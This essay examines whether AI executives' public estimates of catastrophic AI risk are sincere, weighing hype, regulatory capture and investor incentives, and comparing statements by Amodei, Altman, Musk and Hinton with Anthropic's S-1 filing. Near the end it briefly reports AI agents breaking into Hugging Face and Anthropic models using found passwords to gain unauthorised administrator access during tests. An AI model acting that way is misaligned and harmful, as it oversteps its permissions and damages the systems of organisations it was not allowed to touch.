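Economic forecasters may also gain by misstating what they expect, and economists can check their forecasts against later growth. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), assumed that employers pay a forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity she brings by being the most accurate. If everybody correctly predicts 2 per cent growth, she shares the credit. If she alone predicts 4 per cent, she is less likely to be right but gets all the publicity if she is. Forecasters with identical information may therefore publish different forecasts. They tested this on twenty years of forecasts of American output. The consensus beat nearly every individual forecaster, yet many regularly strayed far from it, and how far they strayed varied with the industry that employed them, as the model predicted.

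Forecasters who want to look well informed may instead understate how far their views differ from the common one. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) considers a forecaster whom the market judges by comparing her forecast with what happens. If the market expects her to be honest, she gains by moving her number towards what everybody already expected, because an unusual number is more likely to look wrong later. Once the market understands this, it stops taking her figures literally, and she can convey only rough information. In a winner-takes-all contest, the paper finds that forecasters exaggerate their differences, a result similar to that of Laster, Bennett and Geoum.

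A speaker could have reason to either overstate or understate the probability of AI catastrophe. A little-known commentator gets more attention by saying 99 per cent than by saying 12. A well-known scientist risks less damage to his reputation by staying near the 10 to 25 per cent that many of his peers give. Hinton lowers his own figure to allow for other people's opinions. An honest person should do that if he thinks the others know something, but someone afraid of standing out would do the same. Waiting for the outcome won't settle the question either. An economic forecaster learns within a year or so how wrong she was, but a person who says 20 per cent "this century" will probably never have to account for it.

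### Why a speaker might overstate

Critics who see AI warnings as advertising often call them "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the socialist writer Richard Seymour applied it to Coxon's resignation and the posts that followed. On this view, warning that a machine could destroy humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and so worth an enormous investment. The danger also gives careful people a reason to build it before careless ones do. Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says researchers notice regularities in its output, call them "goals" for convenience, and then reason as if these could cause the model to seek power.

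Seymour reads the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the same way. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during a test. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), which summarises his argument, OpenAI had given the agents tools and relaxed their restrictions, so they were doing what it had set them up to do, and the story of an escape made them look more autonomous than they were. His argument is about whether the danger is real, and he says he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

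His argument is stronger as a claim about which beliefs do well in the industry. A company can profit from a warning that nobody wrote as an advertisement. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* grants that there are plenty of true believers, but argues that it is convenient for companies that the believers' view has become the industry standard. Awe brings in funding, and worrying about what a future AI will decide distracts people from what its makers are deciding now. If that is right, every speaker could be sincere, and the industry would still hear more from the people whose worries were good for business.

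Leigh Phillips replied to the criti-hype argument in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He thinks suspicion is reasonable after the hype over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after false alarms such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. But he argues that past false alarms don't show that there is no real danger.

In April 2026 BBC Future reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had complained about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing". Altman competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, so he would have had a reason to complain whether or not the charge was true. He may still be right, since rivals know the business.

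Another explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. If a licence to train AI cost $50 million a year, a company with revenues of $20 billion could easily pay for it, but a start-up with $10 million could not. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anybody can download and modify. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, from a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, makes a similar charge and connects Anthropic's warnings with its share sale, but it calls most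 of those who warn of AI risk sincere. Somebody could consistently believe that AI might kill everyone and want only a few careful companies, including their own, to have it.

According to the capture theory, a company that wants to keep out rivals should lobby for expensive licences and limits on open models, and against rules that would mainly restrict itself. A company that states a high risk and fights nearly every binding rule does not fit the theory, though it might be after publicity.

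AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decision-making, argues that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives turn attention from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, to a future threat that only they claim to be able to control. He contrasts them with the tobacco industry, which played down the risks of its product. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Nuclear power companies have also always played down the risk of catastrophe.

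Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events in 2023. In March, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She praised the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act. This shows that the warning could be useful to companies. But von der Leyen may have had other reasons to push for this, such as worries about European competitiveness, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a moratorium. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in secret. Experiments would be needed to show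 whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms.

Companies may also overstate the risk to attract staff, though commentators seldom spell this motive out. A researcher who fears AI might accept a lower salary, or refuse a better offer, to work for a company that seems to share her fear. A high number would also put off people who think the subject silly. But recruits sit in the company's meetings and see which projects get computing power, so a founder who faked his concern would have to keep up the pretence in front of the people best able to see through it. If recruitment is the motive, we might expect founders to give staff the same number in private as they give in public, and to give bankers a lower one.

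Some people may give a number because everyone around them does. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, describes months he spent a decade ago with a small group, many of whom worked in AI, who were convinced that it would probably wipe out humanity without very specific safeguards. Their leading figure was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They could not have been protecting share prices, since AI hardly existed as a business. In a group like this, a newcomer who says "I have no idea" may seem not to have done the reading, and one who says 0.1 per cent may have to defend it at length. She might say 15 per cent to avoid both, without feeling that she had said anything false.

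Some of the sharpest critics of the warnings now think the companies' beliefs are sincere. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, allows that OpenAI may have wanted a good test result before a share sale. But he says that the more he talks to sources connected with the companies, the more he believes that futurist ideas drive their recklessness. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. Their view that the belief is real carries some weight because neither wants to flatter the companies.

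A less familiar theory, mentioned in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, is that AI leaders call for a slowdown because they want to stop spending so much on a race that nobody can win. A sincere person may also exaggerate to get help. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that chief executives are "desperate" because they think they are a few years from building something that scares them and would like somebody to step in. He allowed that they may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. An executive who believed the risk was 10 per cent could say 25 because he thought nobody would act on 10.

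### Why a speaker might understate

Most businesses have strong reasons to say that their product is safe. An investor who hears of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe may worry less about the catastrophe than about the regulation, lawsuits and boycotts that could follow if other people believe it. A lawyer will point out that a number given in an interview could be used in court as proof that the company knew of the danger. Public relations staff may worry that the chief executive will sound like a crank. The chief executive may also think that a low number will keep employees calm, or that a high one will persuade a senator to shut the company down.

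Some of these motives are on record. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, first met Musk in 2014, he brought several of the company's researchers to help persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm by pushing into AI. Garrison Lovely retells the episode in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

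At that time, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms. If warnings of extinction helped such firms, Lovely argues, their leaders should have been issuing them constantly. Among them, only Musk explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos, the chairman of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps gained more from AI than any other company, compared the way AI works to the way a microwave oven works.

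A commenter on Lovely's article suggested that these differences might reflect different business models. Microsoft's GitHub platform depends on open-source software, while OpenAI could benefit if the law treated powerful open models as dangerous. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everybody who trains AI, so it would lose customers if a rule kept most of them out of the field. If so, the silence of the largest firms refutes the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but companies that sell access to closed models may still have invented it. Or Nadella, Bezos and Huang may simply have been saying what they thought.

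Lovely argues that even founders known for their warnings face pressure to understate the risk. In October 2024, as Anthropic grew, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Altman, who once spoke freely about the end of the world, had also become much more optimistic. Lovely attributes the change to investors, lawyers and regulators, and suspects that regulators matter most. He concedes that the founders may have changed their minds as the technology developed. He thinks companies no longer need doomsday fears to attract money and engineers, if they ever did.

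Employees may feel the same pressure. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discusses interviews about extinction risk by the research group Palisade. He says such interviews tend to feature former staff because companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from speaking, mostly through their culture but sometimes by refusing permission. He argues that companies would not do this if fear were their marketing. Seymour, by contrast, calls Hubinger's statement officially sanctioned. Both could be right, since a company may want control over who warns the public and when, and one that is about to sell shares has legal reasons to keep most of its staff quiet. But if fear sold the product, we would expect to hear from many more current staff.

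### Objections to the marketing and capture theories

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks all of these theories of corporate scheming are clearly false, and gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them. The leaders who warn of the risk did so before they had companies, and in some cases before they worked in the industry. And the plots, if they existed, would be "incredibly dumb". Krueger likewise calls the idea of a public relations stunt "demonstrably false", since the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic.

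Agreement among independent experts is good evidence that companies did not make the danger up. It is weaker evidence of what any one executive believes, because he might privately think the experts are wrong and still find them useful. The agreement also counts for less if the experts formed their views by reading the same few authors. Old statements are better evidence about a particular person, because a student in 2013 could not have been trying to raise the share price of a company that did not yet exist. But they only show what he believed then. He might have become less worried since and kept giving the same number because it was useful, or become more worried and not raised it because a higher number would alarm investors.

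Alexander's third reason depends on how well the alternatives work. Telling the public that your product may kill them invites bans and protests, and hardly any other industry has tried it. Kayser-Bril cites tobacco and nuclear power to show how cunning the AI companies are. We could also infer from the same history that businesses rarely gain by warning people about themselves, so an insincere executive would be unlikely to do it. But AI companies have raised vast sums while giving such warnings, so the warnings can't have hurt them much.

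None of these objections rules out mixed motives. An executive could have believed in the danger since he was a student, give an honest estimate of it, and support the version of a law that suits his company. The charge of regulatory capture would then be partly true of his lobbying but not of his estimate.

### Weighing the evidence

We can use a likelihood ratio to judge whether a speaker is sincere, just as the senator used one to judge the danger after hearing insiders' warnings.

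Suppose, for illustration, that an executive's public number is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. We then find an old private message to a friend in which he gives the same number. If he is sincere, the probability of a match is 0.8 rather than 1, because people change their minds and speak loosely. If he is strategic, it is 0.3, because he might keep up the pretence or might not have thought about the number carefully. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the probability that he is sincere from 0.5 to about 0.73.

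A more suspicious person who started at 0.2 would reach only 0.4 on the same evidence. If the private number had not matched, the even-handed person would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.22, since the probabilities of a mismatch under the two hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.7. A second matching message could raise that person's estimate from 0.73 to 0.88, but only if it was independent of the first. Ten emails to the same friend in the same week are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

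The 0.3 is the most debatable number. If the private message was to someone he hoped to hire, a strategic speaker would very likely repeat his public figure, and the ratio would fall towards 1. If it was to a co-founder who had already agreed to work with him and had no influence over the press, he would gain little by pretending, and the ratio would rise. If the two figures differ, a lower private one suggests that he exaggerates the risk in public, and a higher one suggests that he plays it down.

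Each explanation makes different predictions about what we should find. These are tendencies, and some of the explanations can be true together.

| Explanation | Private statements | Independent experts | Costly acts | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere report | Match the public number | Many share the worry, if they see the same evidence | Speaker gives up money or speed when the risk calls for it | Supports binding rules that also restrict the speaker |
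| Product hype | Lower than the public number, above all among executives | Less worried than company leaders | Rare, unless they bring publicity | Resists rules that would slow sales |
| Regulatory capture | Lower, or accompanied by talk of shutting out rivals | Less worried, and suspicious of the proposed rules | Company accepts costs that smaller rivals cannot afford | Supports licences and limits on open models |
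| Distraction from present harms | Lower, with more concern about present-day laws | More worried about present harms than about extinction | Little spending on preventing a future catastrophe | Resists rules on present harms and favours distant or voluntary ones |
| Recruitment | Match when the hearer is a recruit, lower with bankers | No clear prediction | Company funds safety work that recruits can see | No clear prediction |
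| Community norm | Match inside the community, vaguer outside it | Worry is concentrated among people close to the community | Few changes in how the speaker lives or works | Follows the community's positions |
| Understatement | Higher than the public number | More worried than company leaders | Speaker takes precautions without publicising them | Resists rules while avoiding the subject of extinction |

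## What the same people and companies tell different audiences

If AI leaders adjust what they say about the danger of AI to suit their listeners, they should describe it differently to bankers, journalists and senators. We can look for such differences in their statements since the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many more people began asking them about the subject.

Pairs of statements are most useful when they come from the same few months and refer to the same event, because otherwise the speaker may have changed their mind or meant something else. There are few such pairs.

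### Dario Amodei

Amodei gave his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent in October 2023, on a podcast hosted by the venture capitalist Logan Bartlett. The estimate was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through model failures, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might provoke between them.

About ten weeks earlier he had testified to a US Senate subcommittee that near-future AI models, like cars or aeroplanes, would be useful machines that "can be lethal if designed badly or misused". He asked for safety tests before release, and hoped that the standards would encourage innovation in safety rather than slow progress. Yudkowsky and Soares quote this passage in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page of their book's online supplement. They appreciate that he admits there are dangers, but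 call the comparison disingenuous because he sees a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe.

The criticism is partly fair. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but nobody expects them to end civilisation, so a senator who heard only this passage would have pictured an ordinary dangerous product. But Amodei was using cars and aeroplanes to explain how the government might regulate AI by testing it before release. He also warned the senators that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. His wider fears were already public, because he had signed the statement on extinction that May. He seems to have told the senators about a danger they could legislate against and left out the others.

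Yudkowsky and Soares also object to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's optimistic essay of October 2024. Amodei wrote there that AI could help humanity reach democracy and Enlightenment values more quickly. They find this a strange way to present a technology he thinks might be catastrophic, and say the rosy picture seems like a distraction. But Amodei also wrote that most people underestimate both the risks and the benefits. He explained that he normally talks about risks because people can do more to change them, and because companies that dwell on the benefits sound like propagandists. So he openly chooses what to emphasize for its effect, which is different from making up a probability.

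In January 2026 Amodei published a gloomier sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he gave the 38-page essay to journalists before it came out. In the essay he calls it a possibly futile attempt to "jolt people awake", but he also says that "our odds are good" if we act decisively and carefully.

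Four months earlier, at the Axios conference in Washington, he had given a 25 per cent chance that things go really badly. The two statements leave very different impressions, but they are compatible. A 25 per cent risk still means three-to-one odds of avoiding that outcome, which are good odds. The more hopeful statement also assumes that people act well, while the 25 per cent does not. Suppose he thought the risk was 10 per cent if governments and companies acted decisively and 40 per cent if they didn't, and that each was equally likely. His overall estimate would then be 25 per cent, and he could honestly give an audience any of the three numbers.

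Anthropic's official assessments sound calmer still. In August 2026 the company published a Risk Report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its February rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report covered the period up to mid-July, while Amodei's 25 per cent was about much more powerful future systems and included misuse as well as misalignment. Because the two statements cover different risks, a reader who knew only one would be badly informed about what Anthropic thinks.

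*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the more serious charge that Anthropic lobbied against measures such as independent agencies and whistleblower protections while publicly presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. A company can support regulation and sincerely object to particular clauses. But if it told the public that the danger called for strong rules and told legislators that nearly every strong rule was a mistake, it would be hard to explain the difference as one of emphasis.

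### Sam Altman and Elon Musk

Altman has generally avoided giving a number, so we have to compare his wording. In January 2023 he told an audience of investors and founders that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The next month he wrote on OpenAI's website that the company would operate as if the risks were existential. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the argument that AI would probably kill everyone. Altman said there was some chance of that, and that it was important to acknowledge it because otherwise people wouldn't work hard enough on solving the problem. He was stating a belief and giving a strategic reason for stating it publicly.

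Altman was vaguer when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a sentence that Altman had written before OpenAI existed about the threat to humanity, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman then said that his industry could cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed the statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

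These two statements were only two weeks apart, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind between them. He told the senators less than he was later willing to sign, and he went as far as he did only because Marcus pressed him. He may have been following the senator's lead out of politeness. But if he had wanted to frighten lawmakers into regulating his competitors, he would very likely have said more at the hearing, especially since he asked there for a new agency to license powerful models.

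By 2025 Altman sounded much more relaxed. At another Senate hearing, he agreed that it would be "disastrous" for America to require companies to seek approval before releasing AI systems. In an essay that June called *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that this had so far been less strange than one might expect, though he still listed alignment as a problem to solve. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

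It is hard to know why he became more relaxed. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI released several models without a disaster, the US government became much more hostile to regulation, and the company needed far more money. Any of these could explain the change, and the first would be a good reason for him to worry less. His alarm in 2026 followed a real incident, but it also came while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. The sale could have given him a reason to sound alarmed if warnings attract investors, or a reason to stay quiet if warnings put them off.

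Musk's estimate has changed less than his tone. In April 2023 he told Fox News that AI could destroy civilisation. He announced xAI that July. In March 2024 he said at a conference that the chance of AI ending humanity was probably 10 or 20 per cent, but that the good scenario outweighed the bad one. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of a good outcome was about 80 per cent, with "only" a 20 per cent chance of annihilation.

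A 20 per cent chance of annihilation and an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome are the same estimate if no other outcome is possible, but saying "only" 20 per cent makes it sound reassuring. Musk began to present his estimate more cheerfully after he had his own AI company. This fits the theory that he adapts his language to his interests, but it also fits his remark in 2025 that he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome. Either way, he could have believed the number all along.

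### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has no AI product to sell, but he has also given two very different numbers. In June 2024, answering questions for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 per cent. He explained that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that 10 to 20 per cent was a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

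He has used his lower figure for different events. That December he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. In April 2025 he gave CBS News the same range for the chance that AI takes over from humans, which could happen without extinction.

People who study forecasting distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what you conclude from the arguments and evidence you have examined yourself. An all-things-considered view also treats other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose Priya, a scientist, thinks the risk is 60 per cent, and three colleagues who know as much as she does each think it is 5 per cent. If she sees no reason to trust herself more than them, she might take a simple average, which is 19 per cent. If she instead multiplies the four odds together and takes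 the fourth root, she gets about 11 per cent. Her own impression is still 60 per cent, because she hasn't found a mistake in her reasoning, but she thinks the others have probably noticed something she missed.

Priya should use the lower figure when she decides what to do, just as a doctor should hesitate to operate when three colleagues disagree with her diagnosis. But a government that wants to pool the opinions of many experts should ask for her original estimate of 60%. If every expert has already adjusted for the others' views, their numbers will be similar, and the government won't learn how much they disagreed at the start.

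Adjusted numbers also make it easy to count the same opinion twice. Suppose Hana's own impression is 60 per cent and Tom's is 10. Tom hears Hana's number, averages it with his own and announces 35. Hana takes this for his independent impression, averages it with her own and moves to 47.5. She has given her own opinion three times as much weight as Tom's, though she meant to weigh them equally.

Musk and Hinton, two of the best-known figures in the field, may not have reached their estimates independently. When Musk gave his range of 10 to 20 per cent in 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton. When Hinton gave the same range to CBS a year later, he said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk.

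Hinton's explanation leaves some doubt about which number he believes. If he defers to the others, he believes the risk is 10 to 20 per cent, and the higher number only describes where his own reasoning leads. But he said that he "actually" thought the risk was above 50 per cent, and gave other people's opinions as his reason for not saying so. That sounds more as if he believes the higher number and states the lower one to avoid seeming extreme, in which case the lower one would be a strategic understatement. He may not have drawn this distinction so carefully himself. He called such estimates wild guesses and a "gut feeling", which presumably applies to both of his.

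He gave two numbers at least 30 percentage points apart on the same occasion, with no company or share price involved. So when an executive gives different numbers to different people, we should first ask whether he adjusted one of them for other people's views.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If an S-1 contains false statements, investors can sue the directors and officers who signed it as well as the company.

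Risk factors, the things that could hurt the business, take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. It says this concern has been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

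Press accounts of Anthropic's S-1 filing mention no probability of catastrophe in it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cites Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent alongside the filing, but Amodei gave that number elsewhere. The accounts also describe nothing in the filing as specific as his warning in September that AI might within six to twelve months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

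Some commentators treat the filing as proof that Anthropic means what it says. The State of AI, a small news site, argued in September that the company had until then had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, since the subject set its products apart from those of its rivals. Now, the site said, the company's officers and directors would have to sign a document about the risks, for an offering underwritten by four of the largest banks. When the filing appeared, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it an unusually candid warning and wrote that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes.

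But the law mostly penalizes companies for leaving dangers out of their filings. If an omitted danger materializes, the company may be sued, whereas if it had listed the danger, it could tell the court that investors had been warned. Companies are rarely sued for listing dangers that never materialize. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not generally seen as a threat to humanity.

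Anthropic's lawyers had little choice about mentioning extinction in the S-1. Newspapers had widely covered Hubinger's post in September, and if the S-1 had left the subject out, a shareholder could have argued that the company was hiding what its head of alignment research believed. The warning is therefore largely a consequence of earlier public statements and adds little evidence about what the company believes. If a company that believes in the danger would include such a passage with probability 0.95, and one that does not would include it with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Somebody who thought Anthropic equally likely to be sincere or insincere should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50 to 51 per cent.

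The exact wording also commits Anthropic to very little. People inside and outside the company have raised the concern, and that would be true whether Amodei privately put the risk at 1 per cent or at 60. The SEC does not check the claim either. The cover of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) must state that the SEC has not judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

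Mowshowitz (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks the company wants credit for its grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it downplays, "quite a lot", both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

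The wording supports his point about the passive voice. "Concerns have been raised" is weaker than Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe". Most of the consequences that reporters quote from the filing are also commercial, such as lawsuits, tighter regulation, damage to Anthropic's reputation and a lack of insurers big enough to cover a catastrophe. Boston 25 News quotes the company as saying that a serious accident at any AI developer "could adversely affect our business".

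However, the form of the document explains much of this. Risk factors are supposed to tell investors how they could lose money, and the danger that AI could kill them falls largely outside that purpose. A lawyer would probably have softened the language whatever the executives believed. If so, the mild wording is only weak evidence that Anthropic is hiding its fears, and the inclusion of the warning is only weak evidence that it has them. Mowshowitz's complaint about costs is also open to question. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. Shareholders who have read this warning will find it harder to complain when the company spends money on safety.

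Other parts of the filing are more informative because they describe events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Outsiders can check claims like these against the records of the organisations affected. US courts have also been strict about how companies disclose such events. In 2023 an appeals court allowed part of a shareholder case against Facebook to proceed because the company had described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when it had already happened.

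Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic lists the same process among its risks. Its models could pass hard-to-detect flaws on to their successors, according to CBS News, and could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate. If Anthropic is going ahead because "better us than them", it should favour a slowdown that binds every company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will slow down only on those terms.

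### Other prospectuses, and later drafts

Musk's SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, went public in June 2026 and offers a useful comparison. Boston 25 News counts 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's filing, which runs to more than 250 pages. One risk factor concerns Grok features that produce more irreverent answers, including an "Unhinged" voice mode. If Mills is right that no company before Anthropic had gone to such extremes, SpaceX's investors read a milder account of AI than the one Musk had given Joe Rogan's listeners.

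Anyone who suspects Anthropic of softening its message for Wall Street should therefore suspect SpaceX at least as much. There are also innocent explanations, since AI is only part of SpaceX's business and its final prospectus came out a month before the attack on Hugging Face, when fewer investors were asking about rogue AI.

OpenAI has not yet had to state its view in a public S-1. It said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, which stays private while the SEC's staff comment on it. But a company has to publish its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains.

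This rule allows a better test of Anthropic's warnings than the finished text does. The company submitted its first draft on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before the public filing, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That first draft predates both the attack on Hugging Face and Hubinger's post. If it already contained the passage on existential risk, in much the same words, then the company did not add the passage in response to September's headlines. If the passage grew stronger over the summer, the change may be due to the SEC's staff, who often ask companies to expand their discussion of risks, or to lawyers or events, and readers would have to be careful about crediting it to Amodei.

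Anthropic has changed some of its words to suit an audience. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anthropic's original S-1 used the new term only in the name of a government centre. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) reports that a later version said the company would use the two terms interchangeably "to avoid confusion". This change does not suggest that Anthropic had changed its mind about what its products are.

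### Which version is the belief?

The change to "super intelligence" is easy to interpret because only the label changed. Statements that convey different levels of danger are harder to interpret. Amodei sounded calmer in the Senate than on Bartlett's podcast. Someone who thinks he exaggerates to impress investors will say the senators heard his real opinion, while someone who thinks he plays down the danger to lawmakers to avoid strict rules will say the podcast audience did. Both would expect his statements to differ, so the difference doesn't show which of them is right.

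We have to know what he wanted from each audience before we can interpret what he told it, and we mostly infer what he wanted from the same speeches. If he wanted the Senate to impose rules that only rich companies could afford, he had reason to sound frightening there, and his mild tone would count against the theory of regulatory capture, but if he wanted no new rules, we would expect a mild tone.

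Each audience can see what the others are told, so if a speaker told one group 25 per cent and another 2 per cent, newspapers would soon report the discrepancy. A dishonest founder would therefore keep his number the same and vary the emphasis, and so would an honest one who was trying to be tactful. Amodei and Musk have both done roughly this, so the consistency of their numbers in the public record is only slight evidence that they believe them.

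## What AI founders said in private and before they had companies

Founders can be franker in an email to a colleague than in front of journalists. In private, they might admit that their public warnings were insincere, or that they thought the danger was far worse than they had let on. Their statements from before they ran companies are also useful, because they did not yet have shares to sell or competitors they might want regulated.

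AI founders still had some audience in private and before they had companies. The sender of an email usually wants something from the reader, and a young researcher with no company may still want his friends to think well of him. But there is now a lot of evidence of what they said, partly because Musk sued OpenAI and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) mentions hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and some embarrassing text messages.

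### Amodei in 2013 and 2017

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser met three visitors to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity formerly called the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, its executive director, represented MIRI. The visitors were Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Amodei, a biophysics postdoc at Stanford. Alexander cites this meeting as evidence that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies.

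Amodei's part in the conversation does not support this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he spends most of his time arguing that Yudkowsky's fears are exaggerated. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy only because that makes them smile, and that covers the world in smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He said it would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to get them to smile in the first place, so it was odd to suppose that its designers had given it such a crude goal. He also suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world might fail, because they misunderstood the world, before they could threaten anybody. He gave no probability of an AI catastrophe. The only annual risk he put a number on was that of an asteroid strike, at about one in 10 million.

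He did take the subject seriously. He agreed that an AI could in principle be very intelligent and care about nothing except making paperclips, and that if a machine predicted the destruction of the Earth, people should turn it off whatever reasons it gave for staying on. Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt had often talked about what MIRI was doing wrong, which suggests they didn't think its purpose was silly.

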